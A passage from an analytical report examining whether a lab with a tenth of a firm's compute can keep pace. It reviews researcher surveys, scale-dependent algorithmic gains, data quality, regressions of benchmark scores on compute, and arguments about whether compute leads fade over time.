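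*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) summarises two older surveys in which researchers did not agree that compute was the main constraint. In the 2016 survey, respondents ranked new algorithmic approaches above hardware as a route to machines with human-level abilities. In the 2019 survey, most expected unlimited compute to speed up progress by at least half.

Gelles and colleagues surveyed more than 500 US researchers in 2022. For their most significant recent project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and only a fifth would buy compute. But two thirds of those who finished the survey were academics, and most respondents were not training anything like a frontier model. Respondents who already used a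 lot of compute worried most about getting enough.

Forethought's interviews from March 2024 are closer to the present question. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. With experiments still limited by compute, the interviewees guessed that progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. In the research equation, with equal weights, fixed compute and no duplicated work, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to σ = 0.5 and a speed-up of 20 to a σ slightly above 0.9.

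The interviewers also asked how much time labs would save by running every experiment at the smallest scale that would work. One researcher said experiments would go 5% faster, another said 15% to 20%, and a third said ten times faster. A fourth said they would speed up "massively". The fifth ranked the change above removing every bug, which they expected to make experiments 1.5 to 2 times faster. The researchers' estimates therefore differ by almost a factor of ten. Five people from the interviewers' own networks are also a small and possibly unusual sample.

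Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a thought experiment to question how much compute alone can explain. They imagine three companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of time and talent:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
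| Quality of staff | median at a frontier company | similar to frontier companies after rapid hiring | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI systems do all its research at 50 times human speed. If compute were all that mattered, the three companies would make equal progress. Greenblatt and Lifland think NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in at most a tenth of a year. By the same reasoning, they expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times.

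The two comparisons may not be symmetrical. As Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge, a week may be too short to start anything, and losing the best researchers may hurt more than having many more of them would help. Labour and compute may also be in balance today, in which case a shortage of labour does more harm than a surplus does good, but they doubt this matters much, given how far research compute has grown since AlexNet. Another problem is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher. It would seem less disadvantaged if the field had developed with that ratio and learned to automate its experiments.

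One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers whether large experiments are the scarce input. The commenter suggests that if compute had grown as it did but nobody could run an experiment larger than AlexNet, the additional chips might have stopped helping. The commenter also doubts that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on GPT-2-sized models.

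One reply is that a company could aim for a smaller final model, so that it has enough compute for many experiments close to that size. AutomatedCorp might choose a final run of 10^25 FLOP and give up a factor of perhaps 1,000 in training compute. By the reply's estimate, that is worth a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The reader agrees that this strategy is plausible. A small lab has to do roughly the same thing, but in the level reading it gives up only a factor of 10 in training compute.

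### What a small lab can test

Large improvements are the easiest to test. Under the illustrative scaling law, a method with an efficiency multiplier of 10 removes 11% of the error above the floor, while one with a multiplier of 1.2, the usual size according to Amodei, removes only 0.9%. Badly chosen settings could easily hide an effect that small or create a false one. A small lab can collect such improvements for its own model, but it will often be unable to tell which would still help in a model a hundred times larger.

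The lab can also test a new model design if the training data stays the same, and it can test reinforcement learning recipes on published models. If a method only makes an existing calculation faster, the lab can check that the result is the same and rent a larger group of chips for a few days to measure the speed. Methods for keeping 100,000 chips working together are much harder to test, because many of the problems appear only at that scale. A new mixture of training data for a frontier model is also much harder to test, because once the data changes, a lower prediction error in a small run no longer guarantees better abilities.

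The benefit of the method that Sutskever hopes to find should be obvious without a precise scaling law, unless the method needs as much computation as human learning may require. In that case it might have no effect in a small model, and the lab couldn't tell a good idea tested on too few chips from a bad idea.

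## Whether better algorithms favour those with more compute

When the firm learns of a method the lab discovered, the gap between them stays the same only if the method's efficiency multiplier is the same at every scale. If the multiplier grows with compute, the firm gains more from the discovery than the lab does.

### What a better exponent is worth

In the scaling law, a method with a constant multiplier lowers the constant a, while a scale-dependent improvement can change the exponent b. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent close to 0.155 for language models in 2022, much steeper than the 0.05 used for illustration so far. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that halving the error with roughly this exponent takes about 90 times more compute.

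Suppose, on the level reading, that the error above the floor is 1.00 for a model trained with 1 unit of compute, and that a new method doubles the exponent but is no better than the old one at 1 unit.

| | Error with the old method (b = 0.155) | Error with the new method (b = 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, 10 units | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Firm, 100 units | 0.49 | 0.24 |

If only the lab has the new method, it draws level with the firm. To do so, it needs exactly twice the firm's exponent, whatever that exponent is, because a hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps. In the growth reading, the firm has 1,000 units, or three tenfold steps, so the lab needs three times the firm's exponent, or 0.465.

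The lab's discovery helps it only until the firm copies the method. The firm's error would then fall by 51%, compared with 30% for the lab. The method multiplies the lab's effective compute by 10 and the firm's by 100, so the firm's lead in effective compute would grow from tenfold to a hundredfold.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for real improvements of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier statistical study of hundreds of language models had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

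They began with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Moving the normalization layers gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding each word's position 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

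Multiplying such figures together exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results implied 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer, reduced the compute these small models needed by a factor of 7.9.

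That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team trained transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) of different sizes. An LSTM is an older design that reads text piece by piece and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back directly at the earlier pieces. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the error above the floor down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. A transformer with the four old components had an exponent of 0.089, so the refinements made since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

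The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain from Hoffmann's correction to the balance between parameters and data. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a reconstructed total of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, the team measures shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two changes account for 88% of the total.

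By the team's formula, the correction gives a gain of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, but about 18 times at 10^24. A small lab that never trained a model with more than 10^20 FLOP would have had little reason to notice the mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better algorithms. At 10^16 FLOP, they find that progress over the whole period might amount to a factor of only 20, less than the improvement in hardware. But the gap between the lab and the firm is far smaller than the roughly million-fold gap between 10^16 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With the measured exponents, ten times more compute in a transformer matches 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more compute in an LSTM. The firm's multiplier is therefore about 2.4 times the lab's in the level reading and about 6 times in the growth reading.

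The effect on the models themselves is even smaller. A firm with ten times the lab's compute would have 86% of the lab's error above the floor if both used LSTMs, and 81% if both used transformers. So the most important design change in the study favoured the side with more compute, but only modestly at a tenfold gap.

The transformer also raised the exponent by only about 40%, far short of the doubling in the example. It could still have put a small lab ahead of a firm with much more compute that stuck to LSTMs, because it was already several times more efficient in the smallest models tested. At the 2023 scale, its 352-fold efficiency advantage would have outweighed a hundredfold gap in compute. A growing multiplier helps the lab as long as no one else has the method.

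These results also complicate the yearly rates of efficiency growth that forecasters use. If developers stopped improving the transformer and only trained larger ones each year, their models would seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary transformer. A lab whose training runs stayed the same size would miss this part of the measured progress, even if it read every paper.

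### How far the curves can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older type of Nvidia chip, so this kind of research is possible on a small budget. But experiments this small are a weak basis for conclusions about frontier models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM run used about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 compute budget. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic, and points out that how much the gains depend on scale might itself change with scale.

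Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result over such a large range of compute. If the difference between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured error at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would be 485 times or about 36,000 times, respectively. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain in both cases. The LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

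Studies of larger models support the idea that some algorithms help more at larger scale. A *mixture of experts* is a model that contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token (piece of text). Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 times from this method, based on earlier papers. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the advantage grows with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP. To check it, they trained a mixture of experts that uses 0.85 billion parameters at a time, and it matched an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 times at only 10^20 FLOP, so the rate of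 growth is still uncertain.

Other improvements seem to shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers. The best were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, the standard choice, in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient in models with 1.2 billion. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests that such gains shrank because researchers had not correctly adjusted settings such as the learning rate for larger models. With the right adjustments, the gains stayed consistent. Poor tuning can therefore make a steady improvement appear to depend on scale, which is a reason for some caution about the LSTM results too.

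The MIT study also leaves out everything after pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, partly because it works poorly in small models. But nobody has published a curve showing how its efficiency multiplier changes with compute.

### Better data as the rival explanation

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that people have credited algorithms with gains that came from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes the difference mainly to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains far more of the mathematics, code and questions that developers want models to handle. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

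Millidge proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data to see which made the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, later did this with one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a lab could benefit from new data without adopting the new recipe.

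This contradicts the MIT study less than it might seem to, because the oldest recipe in the comparison, GPT-2, was already a transformer. The experiment therefore leaves out the largest change that Gundlach's team found. For the period after the transformer, both studies find modest gains from model design at small scale. Patel and Han also suggest that newer designs help mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they keep the calculation from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A small experiment can't measure that benefit, and a firm with a hundred times more compute would depend on it more than the lab would.

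A small team can now reproduce an old frontier model for far less than it originally cost. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy reported matching it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, with an open project called nanochat. Steven Byrnes discusses this case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and guesses that the 600-fold saving came from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips and 8 for better data.

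Ho thinks both explanations are partly right. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In February 2026 he observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

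If data matters most, it is less clear whether the small lab or the large firm gains more. Filtering out poor text seems to help small models most. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text, because they could learn something even from documents whose words were in random order, and filtering left them less to learn from.

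Filtering is still useful at the frontier. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full Common Crawl, 240 trillion tokens in the version they used, would beat a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the compute of today's training runs, which Forethought puts at 10^26 FLOP. Both the lab and the firm would still want to filter, but the firm would probably benefit less.

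The price of data that companies buy from experts doesn't depend on the size of the model. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies. A $100 million dataset adds little to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but it could double the budget of a lab that spends $100 million on training. The firm may therefore have better data because it has more money. The lab can save part of the cost of data by distilling a competitor's model, if that model is good enough.

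### Small discoveries with large uses

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, had already argued in a 2025 guest article for Epoch AI that the best algorithms favour large developers. His team used a model with 165 million parameters to test three improvements that work at any scale, which together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. He estimated from other papers that advances which depend on scale, above all the transformer, gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more and made up perhaps 99% of the historical gain. He concluded that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate these advances.

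A critic interpreted the evidence differently. The transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (a way to reduce the memory a model needs when it answers) all first appeared in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. One H100 can do that in hours, and a frontier training run uses about seven orders of magnitude more compute. Multi-query attention was the only scale-dependent method that Josephson's team had tested, and they measured its effect on prediction error, which it isn't meant to improve.

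The reply is persuasive that a small experiment can reveal a method's promise even when the method is worth far more in a large model. But the critic conceded that these three advances may be unusually easy to spot because they are so large, and that the methods labs now keep secret may be harder to predict from small runs. Even if a lab can find such a method with a few chips, a firm with more compute still gets more out of it.

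Josephson partly answers the claim that small experiments are enough by pointing out that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can afford. This is an obstacle for a university group, but hardly for a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's chips. DeepSeek was closer to such a lab. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson writes that DeepSeek's most useful methods were ones that work best at scale. A lab can therefore be short of compute by frontier standards and still have enough to benefit from them.

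More compute may also make such methods easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a clumsy version of it would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scale. A firm running large experiments could find it with less skill than researchers needed in 2017. The lab's better judgement would then matter most for methods that are still hard to notice at the firm's scale.

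*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of a lab's methods and T is its training compute. Better methods help only until A reaches T. With 10 units of compute, the lab could never get past 10 × 10 = 100, however brilliant its researchers were. The firm would reach 100 with methods of quality 1, simply by using its 100 units. Nobody claims that AI research is really this unforgiving, but the formula shows what the strongest form of scale dependence would mean for the lab.

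The same article suggests that the historical pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to look for. Leading labs expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had reason to develop methods that work well in large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for different methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. There is little direct evidence on how many such methods exist, but they would help the lab a lot. Suppose it finds one that multiplies effective compute by 10 at its own scale but only by 2 at the firm's. Even after the firm copies it, the lab has 100 units of effective compute and the firm 200, so the gap shrinks from tenfold to twofold.

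## How much performance a compute lead buys, and whether the lead lasts

Users might not notice a twofold gap in effective compute, but a hundredfold gap might decide every comparison. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much of the difference between real models comes from compute. They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

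### Separating compute from methods

A score can't exceed 100%, so the last few points take more compute than the middle ones. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score y, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.4 and 95% becomes 2.9. They then fit

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β · log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model.

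C is training compute, so β is the amount a tenfold increase adds. The period term measures how much more the whole field got out of the same compute at a later date. The developer term measures how much more each of ten major companies and three groups of smaller developers got out of the same compute. This is the "secret sauce" of the title. The model term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

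Each of these terms can also be expressed as an efficiency multiplier, 10^(term/β), where the estimate of β is 0.79. The period term for the last of the three periods is 0.69, so shared methods became about 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last.

Adding 0.79 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. Among the 122 models from major developers, β is only 0.47 for the larger 61, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. The table shows what these two values imply for a firm that uses the same methods as the lab.

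| Lab's score | Firm's score with 10× compute (β = 0.79) | With 100× (β = 0.79) | With 10× (β = 0.47) | With 100× (β = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 55% | 29% | 39% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% | 61% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% | 86% | 91% |

A tenfold lead therefore adds 6 to 19 points on this test, depending on where the lab starts. Epoch AI finds a similar effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP gain about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

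### Why compute dominates at the frontier

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in performance. At the frontier it matters much more. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds:

| Source of the change | Contribution in log-odds |
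|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Model | −1.3 |

The contributions don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, but GPT-4.5 performed worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of that date with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues also divide up each model's score, attributing 77% of Llama 2's and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They base their statement that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier on these shares. The shares depend on the baseline used to measure each part, so the change from one model to the other is easier to interpret.

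Elsewhere in the data, methods matter a great deal. Small developers would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to match its models, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek to match its models. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th, even after controlling for progress over time. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years, and better shared methods and proprietary techniques contributed about equally.

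Compute still dominates at the frontier because, by the study's figures, it grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. A 60-fold difference in efficiency is small by comparison, but it matters more between the lab and the firm, whose compute differs only by a factor of 10 or 100. A tenfold compute gap adds 0.79 to the firm's log-odds. In the same regression, Microsoft's developer term is 0.78 higher than Google's, so companies already differ in methods by about enough to cancel a tenfold gap.

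Models from the same company also differ in efficiency. If the model terms follow a bell curve, about one model in 18 is at least ten times as efficient as its developer's average, but fewer than one in 1,000 is a hundred times as efficient. The lab would therefore need an unusually good model under the level reading, and one that this data gives almost no reason to expect under the growth reading.

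The lab has a harder task than these ratios imply, because the most efficient models tend to be small. The evidence for that tendency is weak, but it makes sense, since a team can train a small model many times until it gets one right. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to rapidly growing compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. That follows if the compute gap grows to a factor of thousands, but their results don't rule out that a lab with a tenth of the firm's compute could match it for a while.

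### Problems with the data

The study calculates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of training text. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters active for each token should count. The study's figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, counts all 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion at a time, which gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18 times less. The lower figure must be closer, because DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours could not have supplied the higher one even with every chip running at full speed.

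This correction matters because the compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, and Mertens and colleagues check their results by leaving those models out. DeepSeek-V3 is then the best model. Its score is 1.8 higher than Llama 2's in log-odds, and they attribute 1.5 of that to compute. With the lower compute figure and the same β, compute contributes only about 0.5, and most of the improvement comes from better methods. This is a rough calculation, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data might raise β, but it makes the check much less reassuring.

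The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, also seems too high. Epoch AI's upper estimates for that training run were 100,000 H100s and 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format labs commonly use for training, so the chips could have done 1.4 × 10^27 operations at full speed and perhaps 6 × 10^26 in practice. If the true figure was 6 × 10^26, compute still contributes about 2.2 of the 2.5. The main conclusion therefore holds for GPT-4.5 but probably not for DeepSeek-V3.

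The 809 models are also less varied than they seem. Most come from a public leaderboard of open models, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Many of the small developers had adapted a model that someone else trained, and the study assigns them the base model's compute. These developers are a weak standard for judging Microsoft. Mertens and colleagues also count using teacher models as part of the secret sauce, so distillation inflates a company's apparent efficiency here too.

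A more basic difficulty is that companies with a lot of compute also tend to have good engineers and good data. The developer term removes any advantage that stays constant, but not one that grows with the company's compute. If OpenAI's researchers became better at training models while their clusters grew, the regression would count the resulting gains as an effect of compute. A small lab that suddenly received ten times more compute would not automatically get the data and experience that usually come with it.

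The opposite mistake is also possible, because errors in the compute figures lower β and shift some of compute's real effect into the developer terms. Among the larger models, xAI's term exceeds Meta's by 0.80, which with β at 0.47 would make xAI about 50 times as efficient as Meta. It seems more likely that the equation attributes some of the effect of xAI's compute to skill.

The data ends in March 2025 and leaves out ten reasoning models because it doesn't record the compute they use when they answer. When those models are included, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, though compute is still the largest factor. The results also don't show whether better methods favour those with more compute. The estimate of β rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, as one would expect if better methods helped more at larger scale, but the difference is well within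 the margin of error.

### Knowledge and mathematics

Nearly all these results come from one test, MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, and found that compute accounted for 75% of the best model's score in the first period and 73% in the last. Methods mattered more than on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was worth a factor of 11, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from one company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

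In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 models, some as recent as March 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, then checked whether later models exceeded it more often. On four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, this threshold barely changed from one period to the next. On MATH Level 5 it kept rising, mainly for models trained with a lot of compute.

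The pattern is similar for model size. The best models with 13 billion parameters now reach about 94% on MATH Level 5, up from 3% at the start of the data, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small model can learn to reason through a problem, but it has less room to store facts. A small model can still take a lot of compute to train if developers use an enormous amount of text.

A lab competing on better methods therefore has better prospects in mathematics than on tests of broad knowledge, where compute is hardest to replace. The secret sauce study relies mainly on tests of broad knowledge. The stable limit on MMLU-Pro is also hard to reconcile with estimates that methods become several times more efficient every year. Those gains may have gone mostly to reasoning and to typical models, while the best models at each level of compute were already close to that limit.

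### Why a lead in compute might fade

None of this shows whether a lead lasts. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it doesn't. They compare a company that spends more on training every year with a developer whose budget never grows, which they call "meek". Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods. With the scaling law from the start of this report, the gap in prediction error after t years is

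gap = a · [(h · m)^t · C₀]^(−b) − a · [(h · m · s)^t · C₀]^(−b).

Both start with compute C₀. Each year, compute per dollar grows by a factor of h, the efficiency of methods by m and the company's spending by s. Gundlach and colleagues set h = 1.4, m = 2.8, s = 3.57 and b = 0.155. The table uses these values, with the error above the floor starting at 1 for both.

| Years | Company's compute advantage | Meek developer's error | Company's error | Gap |
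|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6× | 0.809 | 0.664 | 0.145 |
| 3.3 | 70× | 0.493 | 0.255 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 26,000× | 0.184 | 0.038 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 110 billion× | 0.014 | under 0.001 | 0.014 |

At first the company pulls ahead because there is plenty of error left to remove. Later it has removed nearly all of it and can hardly improve further, while the meek developer is still coming down the same curve. The gap is largest when

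t = ln[ln(h · m · s) / ln(h · m)] / (b · ln s),

which is about 3.3 years here. An older and flatter scaling law, with b = 0.057, moves the peak to about 9 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, quotes Lynch's advice to businesses that scale is "a short-term strategy".

Unlike this pair, the lab and the firm have a fixed compute gap. If they share all new methods and the firm keeps exactly ten times the lab's compute, the absolute gap in error shrinks from the beginning by 19% a year, halving every 3.3 years. But the relative gap stays constant, with the firm's error always 70% of the lab's, or 49% if the firm has a hundred times the compute.

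The argument also depends on both developers learning the same fixed thing, in this case the distribution of human text. The amount to learn from it is limited, so the leader eventually runs out and the other developer can catch up. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could break this assumption, because a developer can keep choosing new and harder things to learn. They also point out that a tiny difference in average error can hide a large difference in ability, such as whether a model has learned arithmetic.

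One formula estimates how much text a perfect observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. For a developer with a $1,000 budget, it gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and about 220 after 20 years. That is 17 times more text but still only a long paragraph, so an observer who knew what to look for would still be able to tell the models apart.

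The evidence from real models is mixed. Models that were cheap to run had come much closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro. For models that were cheap to train, which is closer to the small lab's situation, the data was inconclusive, but the gap may have stayed the same or grown.

### When the gap closes and when it grows

A year later, an overlapping group at MIT showed how much the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure of performance that never falls as compute rises. Suppose one developer's effective compute grows p-fold a year and a richer one's grows q-fold, with q larger than p. They call the measure "meek" if the difference in performance,

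f(q^t · C₀) − f(p^t · C₀),

eventually shrinks to zero for every such pair, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit, though the slower one takes longer. Assuming fairly regular growth, a measure without a limit can be meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If performance is log C, the difference between the developers is t · log(q/p), which increases every year. If performance is log log C, the difference settles at log(log q / log p), which is about 0.66 with the growth rates in the table above.

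Log log C grows so slowly that raising C from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP adds only 0.69 to it. Nearly any measure people would want to use grows faster than that if it has no upper limit, so in practice the question is whether it has one.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code after every few hours' worth of work and wants as few errors as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. Both want better models, but success on short tasks can't exceed 100%, while the length of a task has no such limit.

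The same two models can be equally good for the engineer with short tasks but differ greatly for the engineer with long ones. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε. It completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task it has an even chance of finishing is about 0.69/ε steps. Suppose also that the firm has ten times the lab's compute, which makes its errors 30% rarer at every date, and that shared progress makes both models a hundred times more reliable.

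| | Lab | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, now | 1% | 0.7% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Longest task at even odds | 69 steps | 99 steps |
| Errors per step, later | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 99.90% | 99.93% |
| Longest task at even odds | 6,931 steps | 9,902 steps |

On short tasks, the firm's advantage falls from almost three percentage points to practically zero. On long tasks, it grows from 30 steps to nearly 3,000, but stays at 43% in relative terms.

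Research on real task lengths suggests that compute could matter more than this. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that the horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute within two families of models, with some levelling off among the largest. At OpenAI, the horizon and the compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, though some of the growth in the horizon came from better methods. If research has a return of about 1, as the rough estimates earlier suggest, then by the paper's equations half the growth came from training compute and half from methods. On that basis, a firm with ten times the lab's compute could build models that handle tasks about three times as long, and a firm with a hundred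 times the compute could build models that handle tasks about ten times as long.

On some measures, a lead can also grow for years before it vanishes. Fogelson and colleagues extend METR's trend from GPT-4's release for a frontier developer whose spending triples every year and another whose budget is fixed. By their formulas, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks is 25 percentage points at the start of 2026, 32 points in 2030 and 3 points in 2035. Over the same period, the gap in time horizon grows from about 2 hours to 310 hours to more than 120,000. They present these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. A proof that the gap in success rates eventually closes is little help to a lab that needs to catch up within five years.

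### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what people want from a model, so it can't be settled mathematically. Chess programs may improve indefinitely against each other, but for someone who only wants to beat the world champion, a cheap phone has been good enough for years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one index that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. A firm with ten times the lab's compute would keep a constant lead on that index, even as the difference on each test shrank towards zero.

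Public rankings have become more crowded. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons with the lower-rated model. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind.

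This looks like the convergence that the meek models argument predicts, but there are other explanations. More companies releasing competitive models would bring the tenth-best model closer to the best, even if methods didn't spread between companies. People may also be unable to tell which of two good answers is better, which would limit ratings in practice even though they have no limit in theory. Raman and colleagues make no claim about causes, and their analysis doesn't include compute.

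### Best model, faster progress or first discovery

If outpacing means having the best model, the firm always wins when methods are equal, however small its lead becomes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their classification doesn't cover cases where only rank matters, such as a contract that goes to the top-ranked model. The secret sauce study's results also favour the firm here, although less decisively for a tenfold gap than for one in the thousands. But users don't always insist on the best model. Of the traffic that Raman and colleagues could match on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, 70% went to models within 150 points of the leader. A lab that stays close behind could still earn the revenue to buy more compute.

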